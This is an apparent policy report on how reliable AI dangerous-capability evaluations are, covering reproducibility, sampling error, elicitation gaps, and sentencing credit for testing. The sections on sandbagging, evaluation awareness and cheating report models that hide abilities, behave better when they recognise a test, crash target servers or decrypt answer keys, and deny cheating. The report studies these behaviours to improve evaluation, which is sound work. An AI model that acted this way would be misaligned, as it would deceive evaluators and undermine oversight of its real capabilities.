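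- To reproduce a test, a separate team builds its own setup from a written description and measures the same ability. If the scores agree, the result probably doesn't depend on a software bug or an unreported choice.
- To corroborate a conclusion, someone reaches it by a different method. For example, METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk from Claude Opus 4.6, but relied partly on months of public use instead of the company's staff survey.

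A result can survive one of these checks and fail another. A survey with loaded questions may give the same answer every time.

The EU's Code of Practice requires model evaluations to be reproducible, as *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) notes in its guidance for outside evaluators. American practice is less settled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on draft guidance until March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

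### What gets in the way

Even a developer may be unable to repeat its own test if the model or its safeguards have changed. Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards, for example, were different in August 2026 from those in June. The developer can solve this by keeping a copy of the exact version it tested. Tests on people are harder to repeat. The participants in Anthropic's biology exercise, for example, would already know the task if they tried it again.

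Chance also changes scores. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at a standard set of programming tasks. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Scores still varied at a "temperature" of zero, the setting that makes a model's answers least random. Scores on a single task can vary far more. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the model Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A developer that runs a dangerous-capability evaluation only once could get a reassuring score by luck.

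A separate team that wants to reproduce a test often can't get the tasks. Developers keep them private because some contain dangerous details, and because a model trained on published questions may score higher than its abilities warrant. The International Network's guidance allows private questions and answers to reduce the second problem. But the other team then has to write its own tasks, and if its score differs, it is hard to tell whether someone made a mistake or the two sets of tasks differ in difficulty.

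Undisclosed prompts and tools matter most when the model works as an agent. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold, the software that operates the agent, changed scores on one programming benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Different prompts and temperature settings mattered less on a science test of 198 multiple-choice questions, where average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain. Developers' published scores on that test also matched independent runs. So outsiders can reproduce the results of simple question-and-answer tests fairly well but will have more trouble with hacking evaluations, which usually involve agents.

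Scoring is another source of disagreement. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored 60,112 responses from six models on tests of traits such as bias, truthfulness and flattery. In a smaller follow-up experiment, switching between multiple-choice and free-form answers changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points on most of the tests. The two formats needed different scoring methods, so the gap reflects the scoring as well as the wording. Gringras also found that identifying refusals by keywords instead of with an AI judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

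Those tests didn't measure dangerous abilities, but a virology test shows the same problem. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later used a harder format in which the model had to find every correct answer. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) report in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that o3 then scored 44% and o1 35%. Both sets of scores may be accurate, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's would have thought the newer model was no better at virology.

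Another team can corroborate a conclusion without the original tasks or prompts, but only if the conclusion is clear. If a developer concludes only that its model gives novices no "meaningful" help, another team could run an excellent trial and still not know whether its result agrees. Even if the results agree, the teams' different substitutes for real weapons work may share the same flaw.

### Ten tasks out of fifty

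Suppose a safety framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can solve 25% of a certain kind of hacking task. The developer gives its model 50 such tasks, once each, and the model solves 10 of them (20%). That score is below the threshold, but the model's true success rate on this kind of task could still be 25% or higher.

The 50 tasks are a sample of all the tasks the developer could have used. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from sample to sample, is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50, or about 5.7 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, from roughly 9% to 31%. The 25% threshold lies well inside that range, so the developer can't tell from this test whether its model is below the threshold.

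A second tester could reach a different result by chance. If the model's true success rate is 20%, an equally careful team with 50 new tasks has about a 19% chance of seeing 13 or more successes, which would put the model over the threshold.

More tasks would help:

| Tasks | Solved | Approximate 95% interval | Does it include 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 9% to 31% | Yes |
| 200 | 40 | 14% to 26% | Yes |
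| 500 | 100 | 16% to 24% | No |
| 1,000 | 200 | 18% to 22% | No |

At this success rate, the developer would need about 250 tasks to bring the top of the interval below 25%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many tasks.

Running the same 50 tasks ten times each takes less work than writing 500 tasks, but it mainly gives a more precise measure of accuracy on those 50. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes this from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. If the model solved the same 10 tasks every time and never solved the other 40, the developer would know very precisely that it scores 20% on those tasks, but the confidence interval for similar tasks would still be 9% to 31%. Extra runs do narrow the interval when success on each task depends partly on chance.

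Adding more tasks to a benchmark does not correct for bad ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark with 731 public tasks. A review assisted by AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and a review by experienced engineers found 249. Some tasks rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

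If 30% of the 500 hacking tasks in the table wrongly rejected correct solutions, the model would have solved 100 of the 350 sound ones, or 29%, which is above the threshold even though the calculated interval ends at 24%. Adding more tasks from the same source would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number. A larger sample also wouldn't help if the testers had failed to bring out the model's full ability.

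A developer should decide before the test whether to compare the score itself or the top of the interval with the threshold. Using the top is more cautious, because a developer with only 50 tasks would then have to add safeguards or do more testing. A prosecutor would probably respect this rule more, since the developer couldn't benefit from running a small test.

### How completely developers document their tests

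A second team can't reproduce a test unless the first team describes it in enough detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 items include the number of tasks, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, and whether anyone compared an automated grader with human graders. A bad test can still get full marks, because STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting.

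Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts assessed most of the evaluations independently, and the researchers let the companies comment before settling the ratings. Some of STREAM's items are alternatives to each other, which leaves 23 criteria. Each of 16 criteria was partly met by at least one report, but no report met any of the other seven. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion.

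The quality of reporting could vary widely between tests in the same report. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a test with long-form questions about biological risk. Google left out human experts' scores. Reed and colleagues added them and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest.

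These were among the most detailed reports of their time, so other companies were probably doing worse. But three reports are a small sample, and all three researchers had helped write STREAM. They also thought reporting was generally becoming more detailed.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found worse gaps, though mostly in ordinary benchmarks. It compiled about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric, the public record lacked at least one basic setting needed to run the test again, such as the temperature or the maximum length of the answer. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported results, outsiders had supplied on average 16.6% of the basic settings and developers 0.0%.

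For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations had measured the same thing. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the 5% cutoff ignores sample size. Still, a prosecutor shouldn't assume that another tester would reproduce a published score.

STREAM competes with other reporting standards. *EvalCards* (2025), for example, proposes linking every score to the ability tested, the benchmark and the prompts. Any of these standards would help readers, but McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not let outsiders replicate a result if the model, the tools or the test is private.

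### A file that an outsider can follow

Prosecutors can obtain tasks, prompts and logs by subpoena even if the developer never published them, provided the developer recorded them during testing and kept them.

Financial auditors already work under a rule of this kind. *AS 1215*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), requires an auditor's working papers to contain enough information for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job to understand the work, the evidence and the conclusions. The latest version of the standard takes effect on December 15, 2026. The idea comes from a US government auditing standard, according to PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 3*.

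The rule doesn't apply to AI evaluations, but a developer could adapt it:

| What a financial auditor must record | What an AI tester could record |
|---|---|
| The procedures, evidence and conclusions | Model version, tasks, prompts, tools, full logs and scoring rules |
| Who did the work, who reviewed it, and when | The same, with the date of the release decision |
| Which items the auditor inspected, such as check numbers | Every task attempted, and every task dropped |
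| Information that contradicts the conclusion | High scores that the testers discounted, and their reasons |
| Disagreements within the team | Objections from evaluators, in their own words |

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in a programming benchmark because of technical difficulties. The omission may have made little difference, but an outsider trying to reproduce the result would want to know which 23 problems were missing and when OpenAI decided to leave them out.

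Financial auditors must assemble the complete audit file within 14 days of releasing their report and keep it for seven years. After those 14 days, they may not delete anything, and any addition must include a date, a name and a reason. An oral explanation alone can't make up for a file that doesn't show they did the work. A developer with similar rules could prove that it chose its scoring method before it saw the score. It should also keep the tested model so that an expert could rerun the test years later.

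Company lawyers may worry that such a file would also help a prosecutor. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability, and cite the traceable records that aviation requires for software. Their argument is mostly about civil liability. In a criminal case, the file could prove that executives knew about a danger and ignored it. But a company without records would struggle to show that it had tested anything properly, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime.

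### If an expert had to defend the test in court

Courts have their own test of whether a method is reliable enough. The U.S. Code's *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023) requires the side that calls an expert to show that the testimony is more likely than not based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) explains that the judge can't simply defer to whatever the profession accepts.

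The rule doesn't bind prosecutors deciding whether to bring charges, and the rules of evidence mostly don't apply at sentencing. It would matter if a case went to trial and either side relied on an evaluation. At other stages it is still a useful measure of an evaluation's quality.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested five considerations, which RumbergerKirk's *No Sea Changes to See Here in 2023 Amendment to Rule 702* lists. A typical capability evaluation would get a mixed result:

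- Has anyone tested the method? A second team can check a score if the developer kept the setup. A general judgment that the risk is "low" is much harder to check.
- Has the method been through peer review? Published benchmarks often have. Private ones may not have, though a confidential outside review could partly make up for this.
- What is its error rate? The most serious error is to clear a dangerous model. A 95% interval covers only the luck of the sample. The developer could learn more by running the test on models already known to have the ability and counting how many it misses.
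- Do standards govern its use? Several exist, but they are new, and most are voluntary.
- Do experts in the field accept it? They widely use benchmarks, but often disagree about what a score implies for real danger.

*The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, an insider's account of how the rule changed, describes forensic disciplines with no known error rate and experts who routinely claimed more certainty than their methods supported. An AI expert could make the same mistake. In the hacking example, the expert could truthfully testify that the model solved 10 of 50 tasks, but would overstate the evidence by adding that the model was below the 25% threshold.

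### Checking a secret test

Developers may not want to publish their tests because the details are dangerous, models could train on the questions, or the prompts are commercially valuable. These are good reasons not to publish, but a trusted outsider could still check the work in private.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave dangerous details out of their public reports, give those details to an independent body such as a safety institute, and include a statement from that body. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The full audit report would go to the board and in some cases to regulators.

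A developer could use these ideas to have a whole test replicated:

1. Before the test, it deposits a dated copy of the tasks, scoring rules and threshold with an outside body.
2. After the test, a second team works on the company's premises with the same version of the model. It repeats a random sample of the original tasks and then runs new ones that the developer has never seen.
3. The second team publishes a short statement of what it repeated, whether the results agreed and what it couldn't check.

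Both teams would have to agree beforehand on how large a difference counts as disagreement. If each used its own 50 tasks and the true success rate was 20%, their scores could differ by up to about 16 points by chance. With 500 tasks each, the figure falls to about 5 points.

The US government is building some of what a second tester would need. In March 2026, its AI testing center agreed to work with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for secure computing, on ways to evaluate AI while the model, the data or the test stays confidential (NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). This is a research agreement, so a developer can't yet rely on the results. In July, NIST announced a program to test models on data that their developers can't see (PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*). Researchers can contribute their own tasks,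 which would give a second team an alternative to the developer's questions.

The public would still have to trust the second team on the details, as it does with METR's redacted assessments, but a prosecutor could have another expert review the full file. A developer might be tempted to skip the new tasks in the second step, since writing them is slow and expensive. Without them, the second team could exactly repeat a test full of broken tasks and get the same wrong answer.

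## When a test understates what a model can do

Two careful teams can agree on a model's score and both underestimate the model, because neither gave it the time, tools or training that a determined user would. This matters most when a developer concludes that its model can't do something dangerous. If the score is too low, the developer may leave out safeguards its own framework would have required.

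### The elicitation gap and its causes

The elicitation gap is the best performance a realistic user could get from a model, minus the performance the testers measured. If a model solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks in the developer's test, but a criminal group with better software could get it to solve 55%, the gap is 25 percentage points.

The gap between what a test shows and what a model can do depends on the user. A bored teenager might get no further than the testers did, while a government hacking unit might get much further. A developer therefore has to decide which users it is worried about before it can estimate the gap. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about a test setup unless it describes the elicitation.

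A gap can have several causes:

- Too little time or computing. Testers usually cap how many tokens a model may process, and a model that reaches the cap fails even if it was close to a solution.
- Poor tools. An agent may lack a decent web browser, or lose track of a long task because its software manages its memory badly.
- Refusals. A model that declines a dangerous request gets the same zero as one that doesn't know the answer.
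- No further training. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can retrain it. Some developers publish the weights, and thieves might steal the rest.
- Later improvements. Users keep finding better prompts and tools after the testers have finished.
- The model's own behavior. It may recognize a test and act differently, or perform below its real ability.

Testers can deal with the more mundane causes by looking at why a model failed. In its example elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) calls a failure "spurious" if it is easy to fix and unrelated to the model's underlying ability. Refusals are spurious, and so are failures caused by the software cutting off the instructions. METR advises testers to fix these and run the task again, or count the attempt as a success. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, for instance because the model misunderstands a difficult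 technical concept. METR advises testers to try to overcome real failures on practice tasks, but to count any that remain in the final test.

METR called these guidelines informed guesses because it had not yet used them in a full evaluation. The distinction is still useful, because a low score caused mostly by refusals and crashes is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

### One attempt or ten

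Suppose a safety framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can break into a certain kind of computer system 50% of the time. The developer gives the model one attempt at each system. The model succeeds 20% of the time, and the developer reports that it is well below the threshold.

A hacker using a model can try again after a failure. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that five in a row fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The hacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 67% with five tries and 89% with ten. The model crosses the 50% threshold on the fourth try. With ten tries, the elicitation gap is 69 points, the difference between 89% and the 20% success rate for a single attempt.

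Independence matters a lot here. Suppose the 20% is instead an average over two kinds of system: the model has a 40% chance against half of them and no chance against the rest. More attempts then help much less:

| Attempts | Every system alike (20% per attempt) | Half at 40% per attempt, half impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 39% |
| 4 | 59% | 44% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | Just under 50% |

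In the second case, the model never reaches the threshold, however often the hacker tries. A developer can find out which case is closer to the truth by running each task several times, although with few tasks, chance can still make the result unclear.

The calculation also assumes that the user can recognize a success. A hacker usually knows when a break-in has worked, but someone following a model's laboratory instructions may need weeks to discover that the instructions were wrong. Each failed laboratory attempt also uses up materials, and a failed break-in may alert the victim.

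In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how much feedback affects performance. They ran six models on five benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, allowing up to 999 answers per run. In one condition, the models learned whether each answer was correct or received a partial score. In the other, they learned only that the answer had been saved. Repeated submissions improved performance on all five benchmarks, but feedback on correctness helped most on expert knowledge and one of the programming benchmarks.

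Splitting a budget into ten short attempts wasn't always the best way to use it. This worked best on question-and-answer tests and worst on tasks where the model had to work in a persistent computer environment, as a hacker's agent does. A framework that sets a threshold at "50%" should therefore also state how many attempts the model gets, how long each can last, and whether anyone tells the model when it has succeeded.

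### How much a larger budget adds

An early experiment suggested that testers didn't have to worry too much about the gap between what a test measures and what a model can do. METR (2024) tested several versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks. The raw model solved about 5%, and a later version that OpenAI had trained further solved about 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, plus a second model that chose among possible actions, and reached about 38%. This last gain was small enough to be due to chance.

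METR tentatively concluded that it wasn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer had trained it competently as an agent. The agents also stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens per task.

Newer models keep improving at hacking when given much larger token budgets than testers normally allow. AISI and Irregular, another evaluator, tested this with models released through November 2025. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the institute's tasks became solvable only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

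AISI illustrates the danger with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. It found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points. In this illustration, the gain would be about 5.4 points per doubling, so the model would reach 50% at around 660 million tokens if the trend continued, though it might flatten before then. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. If costs rose in proportion, a run at 660 million tokens would cost roughly $130 to $800, which many criminals could afford.

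In another AISI study, which simulated attacks on a corporate network and an industrial control system, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. AISI notes that the person running the model needed no particular technical sophistication to do this.

Small token budgets lower scores most on long tasks, because those tasks use the most tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one simulated attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated the length of hacking task that leading models could complete 80% of the time. It was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A developer that tested only at the lower budget would have understated this length by a factor of seven.

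These results probably apply to the models now in use, since the newest ones in the studies gained the most. But AISI found that a larger budget helps mainly where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. On a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. So a biology score may not rise as steeply as a hacking score.

### Models trained to hide an ability

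A larger budget doesn't help if a model deliberately underperforms on a test, which researchers call "sandbagging". To study it, they train models to score badly unless the prompt contains a password, so they know exactly which abilities are hidden. In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues found that further training could largely recover these abilities.

AISI and two partners later ran a harder test, a game between two teams described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, of which two secretly underperformed on some tests and three did not. The other team had to identify the underperforming models. It first spent up to 160 hours of staff time reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining their internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, and wrongly flagged all three normal models as underperforming.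 In a second phase, with up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

Restoring the hidden ability was easier than detecting that a model was hiding it. Training on a single correct example from the test restored full performance in both models that were hiding ability. It sometimes improved the models that weren't, so the team still struggled to tell the two groups apart. Restoring the ability is usually enough for a developer, since the safety decision depends on what the model can do.

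The game doesn't show that any commercial model sandbags. People had trained the sandbagging models to underperform, both came from one older open model, and there were too few of them to estimate how often such a search would succeed. Models that underperform without being trained to might be easier to catch, because they might reason about it in writing, or harder, because they might resist training meant to restore their performance. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to underperform could resist one kind of further training, though another kind quickly recovered the ability.

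METR's *Progress Report* (2025) provides some direct evidence on a commercial model, GPT-5. When METR evaluated the model in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning, and the review suggested that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. This is reassuring about GPT-5 as long as its written reasoning reflected what it was doing, but later models need their own check.

### Models that recognize a test

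A model can treat a test differently from real use only if it can tell them apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models and found that all of them represent the difference internally. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity. Given one prompt from a test and one from real use, the classifier could pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

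It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes what models do. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues found that models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, faced a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the results very tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and the figures come from one unusual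 task.

In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how the model's behavior changed or by how much. Without that information, nobody can work out how far to discount the results.

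These findings are about Fable 5.2's conduct rather than its ability, and they don't show that it would hide what it knows about viruses. They are a bigger problem for tests of safeguards, because a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test makes the developer's controls look stronger than they are. A prosecutor who saw a high refusal rate would want to know whether the model also refused when nothing in the prompt looked like a test.

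An evaluator that can't resolve this doubt can decline to give a verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognize that it was being evaluated.

### Cheating can distort a score in both directions

Models sometimes get the answer without doing the task. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases where the model recognized a web-search test and decrypted its answers. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched the US government testing center's old logs for similar behavior. On one internal hacking test, at least 4.8% of the logs contained a solution that succeeded by cheating. Typically the model had crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended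 flaw. On two public benchmarks, the rates were well under 1%.

Cheating of this kind makes a model look more capable than it is. But correcting for it can make the score too low, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it without cheating.

METR ran into this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways:

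| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

The middle estimate had a 95% interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

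A developer in the same position could publish only the 11.3-hour figure and accurately describe it as the result of METR's standard method, but a prosecutor would learn much more from all three numbers.

Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Someone has to read the logs, with or without another model's help.

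### Does a known gap make the finding worthless?

Every serious developer now knows that its tests may understate what a model can do. A critic could argue from this that a finding of "our model cannot do it" deserves no legal credit:

1. The finding is true only if no realistic user could get the model to do it.
2. A test shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model.
3. The developer knows that other people often get more.
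4. So the finding gives the developer no good reason to leave out a safeguard.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) offers theoretical support for the second premise. It argues that unless a model cooperates, tests of its behavior can show only the minimum it can do, because a model with an ability could behave exactly like one without it.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because it matters how far the score could fall below what the model can do. Suppose a model solves 2% of the tasks, its score stopped rising long before the budget ran out, and retraining it on correct examples made no difference. Somebody might still get it to 5% or 10%, but it would be surprising if a petty criminal got it to 50%. If the 2% came from a single short attempt, it would rule out very little. The law also requires reasonable steps, not certainty, and developers have several ways to make a finding more reasonable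 to rely on.

Developers can leave a safety margin for abilities that tests miss. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and outsiders improved the scores of a developer's last four models by 6, 9, 12 and 15 points in the year after release. The developer could then require stronger safeguards at 35%, which is 15 points below the threshold. METR recommends that testers declare in writing that their margin is sufficient and that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. Ideally, someone later compares the declaration with what users achieved. However, a margin covers only the gap that remains after proper testing. In AISI's illustration, the larger budget alone added 25 points, which is more than a 15-point margin would cover.

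Developers can also state their assumptions. AISI limits some of its hacking tests to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should likewise present a capability score as a minimum and disclose the conditions of the test. A prosecutor can check, and a customer can understand, the claim that "the model failed with 2.5 million tokens and standard tools", but not the claim that "the model cannot do it".

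A test is more convincing if the testers had at least the resources of a likely attacker. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that even this version did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was itself below the "High" threshold in both areas. Few criminals could match OpenAI's training methods, so this was a demanding test at the time. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets a standard of testing a "reasonable range of ways" in which a malicious party could modify the model.

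Many frameworks are vague about attackers' resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% on this point because its policy ties the effort in a test to the resources of the relevant attackers. The developer lost marks partly because the policy doesn't specify those resources. A framework could do so in one sentence, for example by assuming a group of five programmers with $50,000 and three months.

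Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a developer probably can't imitate the entire machine-learning research community, and suggests that it forecast improvements in elicitation and monitor whether they arrive. This means repeating the test when better tools appear, even if the model hasn't changed. If the new test shows that the model is more capable than first measured, a company that sells access to it can add safeguards, but a company that has published the weights can't take them back, so it has to do its most demanding testing before release.

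Finally, a developer can choose safeguards that don't depend on the test result, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Such caution has drawbacks, as Fable 5's false alarms showed. But an underestimate does much less damage if the company has sealed off its test environments, limited its employees' access and monitored use.

### Gaps that nobody could find and gaps that a company ignored

Suppose a developer tests a model with a large budget, good tools and further training, finds that it can't break into well-defended networks, and releases it. A year later, somebody invents a new kind of agent software that triples the model's success rate, and one of the developer's own employees uses the model with that software to attack a competitor. The finding was wrong, but the developer couldn't have known that when it released the model. The Sentencing Guidelines call for due diligence, which a developer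 can exercise without foreseeing later inventions.

Suppose a model's score was still rising when the developer's test reached its token limit. An engineer asked to rerun the test with ten times the token budget, which would have cost a few thousand dollars and taken two days. A manager refused because the launch was that week. The system card then stated that the model was below the threshold. It would be hard to call this a good-faith risk assessment, because the developer had a specific, cheap way to find out how far the test understated the model's capability and chose not to use it.

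Most real cases would probably fall between these two. Without ignoring any warning, a developer might have skipped a basic check, such as whether the score was still rising, or counted refusals as inability without thinking about it. A prosecutor's view should depend on how well known the check was at the time and how much it cost. In early 2024, a developer could have cited METR's own experiment as evidence that larger budgets added little. By late 2026, after AISI had published several studies showing the opposite for hacking, a leading developer would struggle to defend a single attempt with a small budget. A startup might have a better excuse than a leading developer for skipping expensive retraining, but not for failing to read its own logs.

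Under METR's guidelines, testers' decisions about which failed runs to repeat or leave out should not lower the total score. If the score is significantly lower afterward, METR treats this as evidence that someone was gaming the evaluation.

A developer can also learn after release that its test understated what the model can do, perhaps because a customer publishes a method that gets far better results from it. The developer can then no longer rely on the old score, however careful the test was. Prosecutors would look at how quickly it repeated the test, whether it strengthened its safeguards in the meantime, and whether it kept telling customers that the model lacked the capability.

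## What credit testing could earn in charging and sentencing

Prosecutors have no fixed formula for crediting a company's testing record when they decide whether to charge the company or settle with it. At sentencing, however, an effective compliance program lowers the company's culpability score by three points.

### How the program changes the fine

Suppose a developer's sales staff lie to customers about its safeguards, and the company gains $20 million as a result. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), the judge starts with a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: the company's gain; any loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly; and a figure from a table based on the seriousness of the offense. If the gain is the largest, the base fine is $20 million.

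The judge then calculates the culpability score, which starts at 5 points for every company. Each score has a minimum and a maximum multiplier. At 5 points these are 1 and 2, so the fine range is $20 million to $40 million. An effective program takes off three points. At 2 points the multipliers are 0.4 and 0.8, so the range is $8 million to $16 million.

| The company's situation | Score | Fine range |
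|---|---|---|
| No adjustments | 5 | $20 million to $40 million |
| Full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility, no effective program | 3 | $12 million to $24 million |
| Effective program only | 2 | $8 million to $16 million |
| Effective program, full cooperation and acceptance | 0 | $1 million to $4 million |
| Early report to the authorities, full cooperation and acceptance, no effective program | 0 | $1 million to $4 million |
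| A senior executive took part in the crime, at a company with 5,000 or more employees | 10 | $40 million to $80 million |

These multipliers still seem current, because the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026) doesn't list them among the amounts that rose in November.

Reporting the crime early lowers the score by three points, the same as an effective program, in addition to the two points for cooperating and accepting responsibility. Even a company that does everything right can't get a fine range below $1 million to $4 million, because the multipliers stop falling once the score reaches zero.

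The discount has limits. The judge adds to the fine any profit the company hasn't paid back, so this developer would lose its $20 million even with an effective program. Federal law also caps the fine for a felony, usually at $500,000 per count or twice the gain or loss, whichever is greater. The cap is $40 million here, but in a hacking case with little financial loss it could be far below the Guidelines range, and the three-point reduction might then not change the fine. The fine rules don't cover export offenses, so a developer convicted of an illegal export would get no fixed discount for its program.

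A company can lose the three points in two ways:

- Late reporting. The company gets no reduction if it learns of the crime and unreasonably delays telling the authorities. It may take a reasonable time to investigate first.
- Senior involvement. The reduction is normally unavailable if a senior executive, or someone responsible for the compliance program, took part in the crime, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it. If the person was a less senior manager with substantial authority, the judge presumes that the program was ineffective, but the company can try to prove otherwise. The same presumption applies to senior executives at companies with fewer than 200 employees.

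A company can keep the points despite a manager's involvement if it meets four conditions. The person who runs the program day to day must report directly to the board, the program must have detected the crime before outsiders did or were likely to, the company must have reported it promptly, and nobody running the program can have been involved. An AI developer could meet the second condition by monitoring its staff and their AI agents, but testing models before release is unlikely to meet it.

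### Eleven companies in thirty years

Very few companies have received the reduction for an effective program. Federal courts sentenced 4,946 organizations between fiscal years 1992 and 2021, according to *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), a study for the Sentencing Commission. Judges applied the fine rules to 2,421 of them and gave 11 the reduction, or about one in 220.

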